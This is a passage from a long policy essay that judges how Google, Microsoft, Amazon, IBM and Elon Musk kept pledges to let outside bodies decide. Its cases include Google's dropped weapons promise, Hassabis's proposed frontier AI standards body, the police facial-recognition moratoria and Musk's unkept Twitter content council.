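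### The promise not to build weapons

The council was meant to help Google apply its AI Principles, which Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, had published in June 2018. The principles came out of an earlier employee protest against Project Maven, a contract under which Google was helping the Pentagon to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against the contract, and Google decided not to renew it. A week later, Pichai listed four kinds of AI that Google would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

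Pichai's promise concerned Google's own conduct, so it was not a deference pledge. Google's management kept the power to interpret the promise, grant exceptions and change it. In the original post, Pichai said Google was willing to adapt its approach over time and listed military work it would still do, including cybersecurity and search and rescue.

The promise did affect Google's decisions. In October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. Google also lacked some of the certifications the contract required, so the principles may not have been the only reason it withdrew.

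On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of things it would not pursue. In a blog post explaining the change, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition in AI. They argued that democracies should lead its development, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but no longer rules out weapons. That July the Pentagon awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million, and awarded similar contracts to OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic.

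Someone could defend the new policy on its merits. Russia had begun its full-scale invasion of Ukraine after 2018, and many people who disliked Project Maven would want a democracy under attack to have good software. But Google did not have to convince anyone outside the company. It needed no vote, regulator's consent or notice period, and the consequences were mostly bad press. Its own staff had been the closest thing to an outside check, but they had lost much of their power by then. In 2024 Google fired about 50 people after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

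A promise like this can still be worth having, since it held for more than six years. But nobody could hold Google to the AI Principles the way Yeovil's hospital could hold it to their agreement, so such a promise lasts only while management thinks it worth keeping. Management is most likely to drop it when military work becomes lucrative or politically urgent, which is when outsiders would most want to rely on it.

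### Pichai's call for regulation

In January 2020 Pichai wrote in the Financial Times that AI "needs to be regulated" and was too important not to be. He said that companies like Google could not simply build new technology and let the market decide how people would use it. He praised the EU's privacy law as a foundation and asked for rules proportionate to the risks. He called on governments in general and did not name a decision that Google would leave to them, so almost any law would meet his request.

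While the EU was drafting its AI Act, Google lobbied to put the strictest duties on companies that use AI for a risky purpose, such as screening job applicants, rather than on the companies that build general-purpose models. This would have shifted much of the burden from Google to its customers. The final law, passed in 2024, put duties on both. In July 2025 Google said it would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which Meta had refused to sign, but complained that the Act could slow AI in Europe.

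This pledge counts as kept, if only because Pichai had asked for little. Google argued for a narrower law, lost part of the argument and accepted the result.

Google made a more detailed request in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization" that industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. Google lists several existing bodies as possible models, including the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets rules for the power grid, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the oversight of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission. Google says it has supported some state laws on frontier AI but wants Washington to lead on national security, so it is asking to move decisions from the states to the federal government.

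At first, Google would give up little under this plan. Each company would write its own safety framework and attest, before releasing a new model, that it had followed it. Independent auditors would check once a year whether it had. The company could respond to their findings before they finished the report, which would then go to the new organization in confidence. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, calls the audits "voluntary". Tests of the models against common standards would come later.

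Google's paper reserves the special regulator for the most advanced models and leaves everyday AI mostly to existing law. Tech Policy Press objects that this division lets Google help define what counts as an AI problem. The objection is fair, though Google does ask Congress for some new rules on everyday AI, including protections for children who use chatbots. It also wants Congress to require watermarks "like SynthID", Google's own system. On copyright, Google states without waiting for others to decide that training AI on public data is subject to fair use, a question that many writers and publishers have taken to court.

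### The Hassabis proposal

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a stronger version in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. His standards body would also resemble FINRA, with federal oversight and funding mostly from industry, but it would test the models themselves. At first, companies would voluntarily share frontier models up to 30 days before release. The body would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the US. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

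This is a much better pledge than Pichai's, because it names both the recipient and the decision. If the tests were mandatory, it would reach level 4 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, since every planned release of a frontier model would start a binding test. If they were voluntary, the companies could ignore the result. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become mandatory, and a company that disliked them could argue for years that they weren't.

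Hassabis also writes in the essay that questions about which values to live by, and how the economy should work after AGI, "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone". He wants every part of society to help answer them but suggests no procedure for this, and the standards body would deal only with technical dangers.

The board's membership matters as much as it did for Google's council in 2019. The essay proposes including independent technical experts and open-source representatives. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis added that independent members should be in the majority and suggested winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, thinks judgment and skill at adversarial oversight matter more than academic eminence. He has a good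 answer to the problem that ended Google's council. A committee with an independent majority would nominate independent members. Each nominee would need majority support from both the industry members and the sitting independents, and the supervising agency could veto the choice. The first independent members could not be chosen this way, so he would have Congress name them or set up a selection committee that includes government and civil society.

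### What Google has done since

Hassabis briefed the Trump administration and rival companies before he published his essay, and he told Axios that he wanted the body running by the end of the year. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note that three days after the essay appeared, the White House was reported to be reviewing a similar plan. Fortune (2026) reports that under that plan the SEC would oversee the new body as it oversees FINRA.

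The federal plan then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cites a report that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now planned to set up the body themselves, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. It was still unclear what the body could do to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI had already confirmed it was working with the other two companies on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

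Hassabis's pledge is so far untested because the recipient he named does not exist. That doesn't appear to be Google's fault. Trump has called warnings about AI risk "hoaxes", and *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg advised him against the idea. In October the White House and some leading AI companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as voluntary and a path toward self-regulation.

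The companies' substitute differs from a self-regulator like FINRA, which Thomas says has three main features: compulsory membership, industry funding, and a government agency that can direct or veto what it does. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can supply the money themselves, but only Congress can make membership compulsory and the rules binding. A law would also have to exempt the companies from antitrust rules when they coordinate on safety, which matters a great deal if they are to slow down together.

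Starting without the government could still be useful, because the companies could develop tests and hire staff, and a later law could make the results binding. Thomas suggests something similar as a first step, but in his version a government office approves the testing guidelines. A private body could also give Congress an excuse to do nothing. Google's position on a bill that would put its own creation under a federal veto will be better evidence of its intentions than anything in the essay.

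Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" and says the real dispute is over who writes the rules. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* points out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups would struggle. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, so most small companies would be exempt until their models could compete with Google's.

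The companies' working group has considered several well-known people for chief executive of the new body, according to the report that Stan relays. If the plan goes ahead in this form, the companies will choose the person who oversees the standards for their own models, much as Google chose its own advisers in 2019.

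## Microsoft, Amazon and IBM: waiting for a law on facial recognition

In June 2020 Amazon and Microsoft said they would keep facial recognition from the police while Congress worked out rules for it. IBM gave up its product the same week. Economists call an act a costly signal if it would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it. These pledges should have cost more than Google's council did, because a company that stops selling a product loses the revenue, but the actual cost was smaller than it looked.

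### How the police use it, and whom it gets wrong

Police forces mostly use facial recognition to identify people in pictures. An officer uploads an image, such as a still from a security camera. The software converts the face into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for every face in a database, often one of old mugshots. It returns the closest matches, each with a similarity score. Someone has to set the minimum score for a match, and a lower minimum finds more culprits but also more innocent people who look like them. The same technology can also scan live video of a street, which worries civil-liberties groups even more because it lets the police follow people who aren't suspected of anything.

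In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well commercial software could tell a person's sex from a photograph. IBM's software was wrong about almost 35 per cent of darker-skinned women and less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men, according to Consumer Reports. A year later Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji found a similar disparity in Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis software. Amazon disputed their findings.

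Matching faces to mugshots has shown problems similar to those found in guessing someone's sex. In a 2018 test, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran members of Congress through Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them with mugshots, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. A disproportionate number of the 28 were people of colour. Amazon generally responds to such results by saying that false matches show the need for a sensible threshold. In December 2019, a large federal study found that facial recognition programs misidentified people of colour more often than white people and women more often than men, Government Technology reported. Amazon had not submitted its software to the federal agency that runs such tests. Microsoft had, and in 2018 its algorithms ranked first or second for accuracy on most measures.

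### Asking for rules while still selling

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, asked for regulation of facial recognition in July 2018, after an outcry over the company's work for the US immigration agency. Microsoft said that contract did not involve facial recognition. In *Facial recognition technology* (2018), Smith argued that it made more sense to "ask an elected government to regulate companies" than to expect unelected companies to regulate the government. He wanted Congress to appoint a bipartisan commission of experts and then pass a law. He listed questions for the law to settle, such as whether the police could use an unaided match as evidence of guilt and whether the software should meet a minimum standard of accuracy.

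Smith's pledge to defer to Congress was unusually clear, but it allowed Microsoft to keep selling facial recognition while Congress deliberated. Smith said the company had turned down some customers where it saw greater risks to human rights. Emails that the ACLU obtained in a lawsuit show that Microsoft also pitched its software to the federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and trained its staff between September 2017 and December 2018. The DEA tried the software but had not bought it by November 2018, because of criticism of the FBI's use of similar technology. That criticism seems to have delayed the sale more than any caution at Microsoft did.

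In September 2019, Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, told reporters, "Our public policy team is actually working on facial recognition regulations," as quoted in The Register's *Amazon, maker of racist and sexist facial recog, to suggest regulations* (2019). He added that nobody would want to "put the brakes on" a technology with such good uses. Within hours, a coalition of technology trade groups urged Congress not to forbid police use, according to GeekWire's *Tech industry continues push to shape federal facial recognition laws*.

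Lawmakers still decide when a company drafts a bill, because they can rewrite or reject it. But they need information to do that well, and Amazon was slow to provide it. Congressman Jimmy Gomez complained in *Rep Gomez Letter to Jeff Bezos* (Gomez, 2020) that the company had largely ignored questions he had been asking about Rekognition for nearly two years.

### The law Microsoft wanted in Washington State

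In 2019, legislators in Washington, Microsoft's home state, considered a moratorium, a temporary ban on government use of facial recognition. Biometric Update's *Duelling Washington State facial recognition bills spark regulation debate* reports that a Microsoft lawyer told a committee the bill would block good uses. Smith had earlier declined to support a moratorium on police use when Buolamwini asked him about one at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

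The following year Microsoft backed Senate Bill 6280, whose sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, worked for Microsoft when the legislature was not sitting. The Senate approved it by 30 votes to 18, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Senate passes Nguyen bill to regulate facial recognition technology* (2020), and the governor signed it on 31 March 2020. Smith described its main provisions in Microsoft's *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition* (2020):

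- **Surveillance.** The authorities need a warrant to track someone persistently or identify people in real time, except in emergencies or, with a court order, to find a missing person or identify a dead one.
- **Disclosure.** An agency must announce what it wants the software for, publish its rules for using it and hold public meetings.
- **Human review.** A trained person must check any result that could cost someone an important service.
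- **Testing.** The supplier must let outsiders test the software for accuracy and bias.

The ACLU of Washington had supported moratorium bills in both years and thought this law was worse than it looked. It objected that the warrant rule didn't cover other searches, including routinely comparing a still photograph with a database. The law had no enforcement mechanism, and agencies could use the software to help decide who got housing or health care as long as somebody reviewed the result. The governor also vetoed a task force that would have given community representatives a say. According to Inside Privacy's *Washington enacts new facial recognition law*, he said the budget had no money for it.

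The ACLU mainly objected that the people most affected by the technology should first decide whether the police could use it at all. Smith thought the law succeeded because legislators had stopped arguing about whether to allow the technology and started discussing how to allow it. He thanked Representative Debra Entenman for her leadership on the issue, although she had sponsored that year's moratorium bill.

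It is hard to say whether Microsoft's bill displaced a moratorium. The 2019 debate had ended in deadlock, so without the bill there may have been no law at all. But a milder bill gives hesitant legislators an alternative to a moratorium, and Microsoft clearly wanted them to have that option.

The legislature still made the decision. The ACLU acknowledges that lawmakers in the House improved the first draft, which Microsoft had strongly supported, and the state's association of sheriffs and police chiefs also opposed the bill, for reasons roughly opposite to the ACLU's. Microsoft therefore kept its 2018 pledge in Washington, with a reservation about Nguyen's role as sponsor. Smith disclosed Nguyen's job, and state legislators often have other jobs, but a sponsor has far more influence over a bill than someone who casts one vote in 48. The law also required little of Microsoft, because most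 of the duties fell on public agencies and the main duty on suppliers was to allow outside testing, which Microsoft had already accepted.

### Three announcements in four days

On 25 May 2020 a white police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests against police racism spread across the country. IBM acted first, with a letter to Congress described in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020). Amazon followed with a two-paragraph post, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. Smith announced Microsoft's policy at an online event, and *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition* (Vanian, 2020) quotes him.

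| Company | What it said it would stop | For how long | Role for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 8 June | Offering "general purpose" facial recognition to anyone | No end date | To join a national discussion of police use |
| Amazon, 10 June | Police use of its facial recognition, except to find missing children and trafficking victims | One year | To use the year to pass "appropriate rules" |
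| Microsoft, 11 June | Sales to US police departments | Until there is a national law "grounded in human rights" | To pass that law |

Microsoft had no existing police business in the United States to lose, as Smith said in the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). Most police departments were buying from lesser-known firms, according to The Independent. Amazon did have police customers, so its pause cost the most at the time.

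Microsoft did take a political risk with its federal contracts, which are worth far more to it than any sheriff's order for facial recognition software. Richard Grenell, a former acting director of national intelligence, said the government should bar the company from federal contracts because of its decision, and President Trump reposted his message.

### Amazon: a pause with narrow terms

Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium* noted that by May 2021 Congress had passed no law and did not seem close to passing one. Amazon then extended its pause beyond the one year it had promised. The Associated Press' *Amazon to continue pause on police use of facial recognition* reported that the company did not say why, or how long the pause would now last.

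The pause is still in force. AWS, the Amazon division that sells Rekognition, updated its service terms in May 2026. They bar "police departments" from using the face comparison feature "in connection with criminal investigations". Police may still use it to look for missing persons, and may use Rekognition's other features, such as recognising weapons in photographs. The terms do not specify whether a federal agency like the FBI counts as a police department.

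In 2020 Amazon didn't answer reporters who asked about federal agencies. In January 2024 FedScoop found that the Justice Department had disclosed an FBI project called Tyr, then in its "initiation" phase. The FBI was adapting Rekognition to find "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information" in images and videos. Amazon replied that it was false to suggest it had relaxed the pause, because Rekognition has many features that don't involve faces. Project Tyr may well use only those features, but neither Amazon nor the department would say whether the FBI could use face comparison. The news site Nextgov had reported in 2019 that the FBI was testing Rekognition's face matching on surveillance video.

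The AWS terms make the question harder to answer. Just before the section on the pause, they set rules for "Law Enforcement Agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations. For example, a trained person must examine the evidence before anyone acts on a match, and the agency must tell the public that it uses the technology. AWS links to an FBI statement as a model for this disclosure. These rules would apply to nobody if the pause covered every such agency.

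Amazon may not consider the FBI a police department, or the rules may be left over from before the pause. Amazon told shareholders in 2022 that in early 2020 it had consulted police customers and civil-society groups about its law-enforcement policies, so it may be keeping the rules for when it resumes sales.

Outsiders can't settle the matter from government records either, because the FBI's AI inventory names hardly any of the suppliers behind the bureau's most sensitive systems. FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* reported in January 2026 that the inventory had grown from 19 uses to 50 in a year. About five of the new projects use suggested facial matches and other data to produce leads for investigators.

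It is also disputed whether Amazon kept its promise in Britain. Charles Forrest, a former AWS account manager, says the company sold Rekognition to British police despite the pause, and documents from his lawsuit describe its use on millions of mugshots. Nobody had verified the documents when Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* reported on them, and Amazon denies breaking its promise. But Biometric Update's *Amazon firm* cites Financial Times reporting that British police went on using Rekognition after the announcement. Amazon had not publicly promised to close existing accounts, but its 2020 post announced a pause on police *use* and did not mention new sales or the United States. If the Financial Times reporting is right, Amazon did not do what it said in Britain. Forrest's lawsuit is about whether the company dismissed him unlawfully, so it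 could end without settling what the police used.

As far as anyone has shown, Amazon has kept its pause on facial recognition for American police departments, and for much longer than it promised. Congress has not produced the rules Amazon said it was waiting for, so the company's deference to Congress is untested.

### Microsoft: a ban that stops at the federal government

A week after his announcement, Smith declined to extend the pledge to federal agencies. In FedScoop's *Microsoft president won’t commit to moratorium on sale of facial recognition*, he says that no federal law-enforcement agency was using Microsoft's facial recognition and that the federal government does much besides law enforcement. The exception was important because the police customers Microsoft had been pursuing were federal agencies such as the DEA.

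Microsoft later wrote a rule for local police that is slightly broader than its pledge. In 2023 a spokeswoman pointed reporters to a policy that prohibits use of the company's Azure Face service "by or for state or local police in the US", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *IBM returns to facial recognition market*. The word "for" should also cover contractors who run searches for a police department. Microsoft separately bans American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. Congress has not passed a national law on police use, so the 2020 pledge still applies in 2026.

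Civil-rights groups have mostly criticised what the pledge leaves out. In *Civil rights groups urge Microsoft to end NYPD partnership*, Vanian (2020) reports that eighteen groups asked the company to stop working on the Domain Awareness System, a New York police surveillance network. They accused Microsoft of seeking praise for one decision while helping the police to spy on people in another way. This criticism of Microsoft's priorities is fair, but the pledge covered only facial recognition, so the New York work did not break it.

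More awkwardly, a ban on using Azure Face does not cover facial recognition that customers build themselves, or install from another firm, on Microsoft's general cloud services. Smith himself had pointed out this possibility in 2018 and admitted that it is much harder for a company to control.

Microsoft's pledge applied even in Washington, its home state, which already had a law setting out how police could use facial recognition. Smith had called that law "an early and important model" and recommended it to Congress, but he had promised to wait for a national law before selling to police. If the company had only wanted friendly rules before it started selling, it already had them in Washington. This is the best evidence that the pledge was more than a lobbying tactic, although the police of one state are a small market to give up.

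Microsoft has apparently kept its promise not to sell facial recognition technology to police departments. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon has been tested on whether it would let Congress decide, but Microsoft made the firmer commitment by saying it would not resume sales until a law was passed.

### IBM: what "general purpose" meant

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, announced a decision the company had already made and called for a national discussion of whether and how the police should use the technology. IBM never said it would wait for a law. Its promise concerned its own conduct, like Google's promise on weapons, so none of the five outcomes applies. The important words in the promise were "general purpose", which IBM did not specifically define, as Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics and general purpose fear* points out.

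Two months after the letter, IBM won a £7 million contract to help British police search their databases, including for biometric matches. In 2023 it won a £54.7 million contract to run and extend the Home Office's biometric matching platform, which Fujitsu had built. The notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, divides the work into five stages. The first two concern fingerprints, and the third puts face matching for immigration on the platform, which the notice describes as "an enabler for Strategic Facial Matching for Law Enforcement".

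IBM told reporters that the work was "consistent with our 2020 commitment" (WRAL TechWire, *Amnesty International exec questions IBM's $70M facial recognition deal with UK*, 2023). Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International objected to the contract's use in immigration enforcement. Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK told Liberty Investigates that IBM was trampling on George Floyd's memory to win the work (*IBM promised to back off facial recognition*).

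IBM has a literal defence, since a system built to order for one government is not a general-purpose product that any police department can buy. But few people who read the letter during the protests would have guessed that it left IBM free to build a face-matching platform that would later serve the police. The errors that had troubled people in 2020 also occurred in Britain. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Home Office tests of the face search that British police already used found that it produced more false matches for women than for men and that its performance varied by race. Forces ran more than half a million of these searches between 2018 and 2024.

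Archived copies show that Krishna's letter disappeared from IBM's website in early 2022, according to TechSpot's *IBM vowed to dial back facial recognition tech*. That was more than a year before IBM signed the larger contract, so it is weak evidence that the company was preparing for that contract. But IBM was still citing the letter's commitment in its defense after the letter was gone from its website.

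IBM has kept the promise in Krishna's letter only on a narrow reading.

### When the law does not come

Smith asked Congress for a law in both 2018 and 2020. In 2018 Microsoft could keep selling facial recognition while it waited, so it lost nothing by the delay. In 2020 it promised not to sell the technology to police departments until Congress acted, which gave it a reason to want a law soon. This was an improvement, and a request for regulation is easier to judge when the reader knows what the company will do in the meantime.

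But the pauses put little pressure on Congress, because police departments already had facial recognition software or could buy it from other companies. Smith had predicted this in 2018, when he wrote that problems would remain if only one or several companies changed their practices.

Without a law, each company kept deciding the questions it had said were for Congress. Amazon decided that police could use facial recognition to search for missing persons, and Microsoft decided to leave federal agencies out of its pledge. The longer Congress does nothing, the more such a pause resembles an ordinary company policy. Caitlin Seeley George, of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, told FedScoop that companies like Amazon can decide "what their word means" and change their minds at any point.

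Even a new law might not resolve whether Microsoft's condition had been met, because the company did not say who would judge whether the law was "grounded in human rights". Michigan Public (2020) reported that the police-reform bill before Congress in June 2020 would have limited facial recognition by federal law enforcement and banned its use with police body cameras. It is unclear whether Microsoft would have started selling to city police if that bill had passed. If Congress copied Washington State's law, Microsoft would probably say its condition had been met, and the ACLU would disagree.

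Microsoft could have listed what the law had to contain and set a date to review its policy if no law had passed. Amazon's original one-year limit at least forced the company to make a new decision publicly in 2021, with reporters asking for its reasons, but its current terms set no date for a review.

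## Elon Musk: the Twitter content council and calls for AI regulation

Elon Musk bought the social network Twitter for $44 billion on 27 October 2022. The next day he tweeted that Twitter would form a "content moderation council with widely diverse viewpoints". He added: "No major content decisions or account reinstatements will happen before that council convenes."

Anyone can check whether a council has met and whether a banned account is back, but Musk named no members of the council and gave no timetable for it, as Axios' *Musk* (2022) noted. Wagner, Roof and Hammond (2022), in *New Twitter owner Elon Musk says a council with ‘widely diverse viewpoints’*, took him to mean that the council would decide whether users like Donald Trump could return. His condition required only that it meet, so he could have kept his word by briefly convening a few people and ignoring their advice.

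### Three weeks later

In early November Musk met the leaders of several civil-rights groups, including the NAACP and Color of Change. According to Fortune (2022), he repeated the promise and invited them all to join the council. He then tweeted that no banned user would return until Twitter had "a clear process for doing so", which he expected to take at least a few more weeks.

On 18 November, before any council had met, Musk restored the accounts of the comedian Kathy Griffin, the psychologist Jordan Peterson and the Babylon Bee, a Christian satire site. That evening he asked Twitter's users to vote on reinstating Trump, whom the previous management had banned after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Trump's account returned a day later. The Washington Times (2022) reported Griffin's return while the Trump poll was still open, so Musk had bypassed the council before users had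 decided anything.

Musk withdrew the pledge in a reply to a follower who had accused him of lying about the council. He wrote that "a large coalition of political/social activist groups" had agreed not to starve Twitter of advertising if he accepted this condition, but "They broke the deal" (Business Today, 2022). The groups denied this, according to Invezz (2022), and said that Musk had broken his promises to them.

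Part of Musk's complaint is true. By 7 November the NAACP and the Anti-Defamation League, whose leaders had both talked to him, were asking advertisers to pause their campaigns. But this may not have done much damage. Several people at media agencies told Marketing Brew (2022) that activists had played no part in their decisions about Twitter.

The dates are a bigger problem for his explanation. Musk announced the council on 28 October, days before he met the groups, and mentioned no deal. He also made the promise publicly, to users and advertisers as well as activists, so a quarrel with a few organisations did not release him from it. He gave his reason only after he had restored the accounts and somebody challenged him.

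Twitter already had a body that could have done some of the new council's work. About 100 outside organisations sat on its Trust and Safety Council, formed in 2016, and advised the company on matters such as harassment and child safety. Twitter dissolved it on 12 December, shortly before its members were due to meet the company. Patricia Cartes, who had set the council up as a Twitter employee, told O'Brien and Ortutay (2022) that "there's no more checks and balances". The council could only advise, and Musk had never promised to listen to it, so closing it broke no pledge. But by mid-December he had still not formed the new council.

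### The polls

Musk consulted Twitter's users instead. He ran the polls from his own account, usually for 24 hours.

| Question | Date | Votes | Result | What Musk did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore Trump's account? | 18–19 November 2022 | 15 million | 51.8% yes | Restored it at once |
| Offer a general amnesty to suspended accounts? | 23–24 November 2022 | About 3 million | 72% yes | Said it would begin the next week |
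| Lift the suspension of several journalists now, or in a week? | 15–16 December 2022 | 3.7 million | 59% now | Lifted most of the suspensions |
| Should Musk step down as head of Twitter? | 18–19 December 2022 | 17.5 million | 57.5% yes | Handed over the job in June 2023 |
| Restore Alex Jones, a conspiracy theorist? | December 2023 | About 2 million | 70% yes | Restored his account |

Musk carried out the result of every poll, at least roughly, whereas Facebook went against its users' vote in 2012. Turnout was also much higher in Musk's polls. Even so, the Trump poll would have been only advisory under Facebook's 30 per cent turnout threshold. The Jakarta Post's *Trump Twitter account reappears after Musk poll* (2022) compares the 15 million votes with Twitter's 237 million daily users, and 30 per cent of those users would be about 71 million.

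Anyone with an account could vote, and people with several accounts could vote more than once. Musk admitted during the Trump poll that bots, or automated accounts, were affecting the numbers, according to Daily Mirror's *Twitter lifts Donald Trump ban after Elon Musk’s poll* (2022). The winning margin was about 540,000 votes, and outsiders can't tell how many of those came from people. The people who did vote weren't a fair sample of users either, because Musk's followers were far more likely to see the question.

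Musk also chose which questions to put to users, and sometimes he had already said what he expected to do. In May 2022, before he owned the company, he called Trump's ban a mistake and said he would reverse it. In November he told a court in Delaware that he expected to find somebody else to run Twitter, a month before he asked users whether he should step down. Also that November, people urged him to restore Alex Jones, who had spread the lie that the massacre at Sandy Hook elementary school was a hoax. Musk refused without holding a vote. His first child had died in infancy, and he said he had no mercy for anyone who exploited the deaths of children. A year later he put the question to users, and Jones returned to the platform.

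The journalists' case is the best evidence that the polls constrained him at all. Musk had suspended several reporters who had written about an account that tracked his private jet. His first poll had four options, and the most popular was to restore their accounts immediately. He said there were too many options and ran the poll again with two. Immediate restoration won again, and this time he complied.

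Before the Trump poll closed, Musk did not say whether he would follow the result, the news agency AFP reported in The Vibes' *Elon Musk asks Twitter users if Trump should be reinstated* (2022). The vote was therefore advisory, and he chose to follow it. The vote on his own job appeared binding, because he wrote beforehand that he would abide by it. He kept that promise, though he took nearly six months to install Linda Yaccarino as chief executive. He still kept much of his power, because he remained the owner and took charge of the company's products and technology.

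On 18 December, after an angry reaction to a ban on links to rival social networks, Musk made a much broader pledge: "Going forward, there will be a vote for major policy changes." He also agreed with a user who suggested that only paying subscribers should vote on policy. About a month later, in January 2023, Twitter cut off the independent apps that many people used to read it, without a user vote. It also held no vote in July, when it limited how many posts a user could read in a day and Musk changed the network's name to X.

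A poll was a poor replacement for the council. A group with diverse views might have explained why one suspended account should return and another should not, and could have applied the same reasons to later cases. The amnesty poll asked about thousands of accounts at once, with an exception for people who had broken the law or sent "egregious spam". Twitter's management then had to decide which accounts the exception covered. Cartes saw the polls as a sign that Musk "doesn't really care as much about what experts think".

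### Asking for AI regulation

Musk has called for AI regulation longer than almost any other executive. In October 2014 he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that he was inclined to favour regulatory oversight of AI, perhaps at the national and international level. In July 2017 he told a meeting of US governors that AI was "a rare case where we need to be proactive in regulation", because it would be too late by the time governments reacted. He called AI a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation, according to Fortune (2017).

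These calls were too general to check, and for years Musk had no large AI laboratory of his own to regulate. He had left OpenAI's board in 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if they did not. Two weeks earlier he had incorporated a new AI company, xAI. No government imposed a moratorium and no leading laboratory paused, and xAI released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. Musk had asked for a pause that applied to everyone, so he did not break his word by going ahead without one, but his company benefited from the lack of a pause.

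His support for California's Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024 was much more specific. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to test them and guard against catastrophic harm. Musk wrote that this was "a tough call and will make some people upset", but that California should probably pass it. Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill* quotes him giving the same reason he had given for years, that governments regulate any technology that is "a potential risk to the public".

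*Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California's AI bill* (2024) points out that xAI would have had to obey the bill too, even though Musk had pledged to leave California. Many of his peers opposed the bill, including the investor Marc Andreessen and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, according to Fortune (2024). The bill would have burdened xAI, which was younger and trying to catch up, as much as OpenAI, which Musk was suing at the time. That makes it less likely that he supported the bill just to burden OpenAI. This is the clearest case in which Musk's actions matched what he had been saying, because he backed a binding law, with a public text, that covered his own company.

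Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so nobody found out how xAI would have behaved under it. The pledge is untested.

### xAI and the laws that passed

In July 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter deals with severe risks from the most advanced models. The company said other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright rules an overreach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Musk had called for regulation since 2014, and the choice fits his warnings, which were about catastrophe and rarely about copyright. xAI must still comply with the rest of the Act, and the European Commission says it must show in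 some other way that it does.

In the United States, xAI has sued three states over their AI laws.

California's law requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. xAI sued in December 2025, days before the law took effect, and argued that it violated free speech and would expose trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, and complained of the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. xAI appealed. The appeal court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

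Colorado's law aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place to live. xAI sued in April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side two weeks later. Colorado agreed to hold off enforcement, and in May it replaced the law with a milder one. EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the change, says the new version drops many of the provisions xAI had challenged. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* notes that legislators had been trying to revise the law ever since the governor signed it in 2024, so the lawsuit may have contributed to the change but wasn't the only cause.

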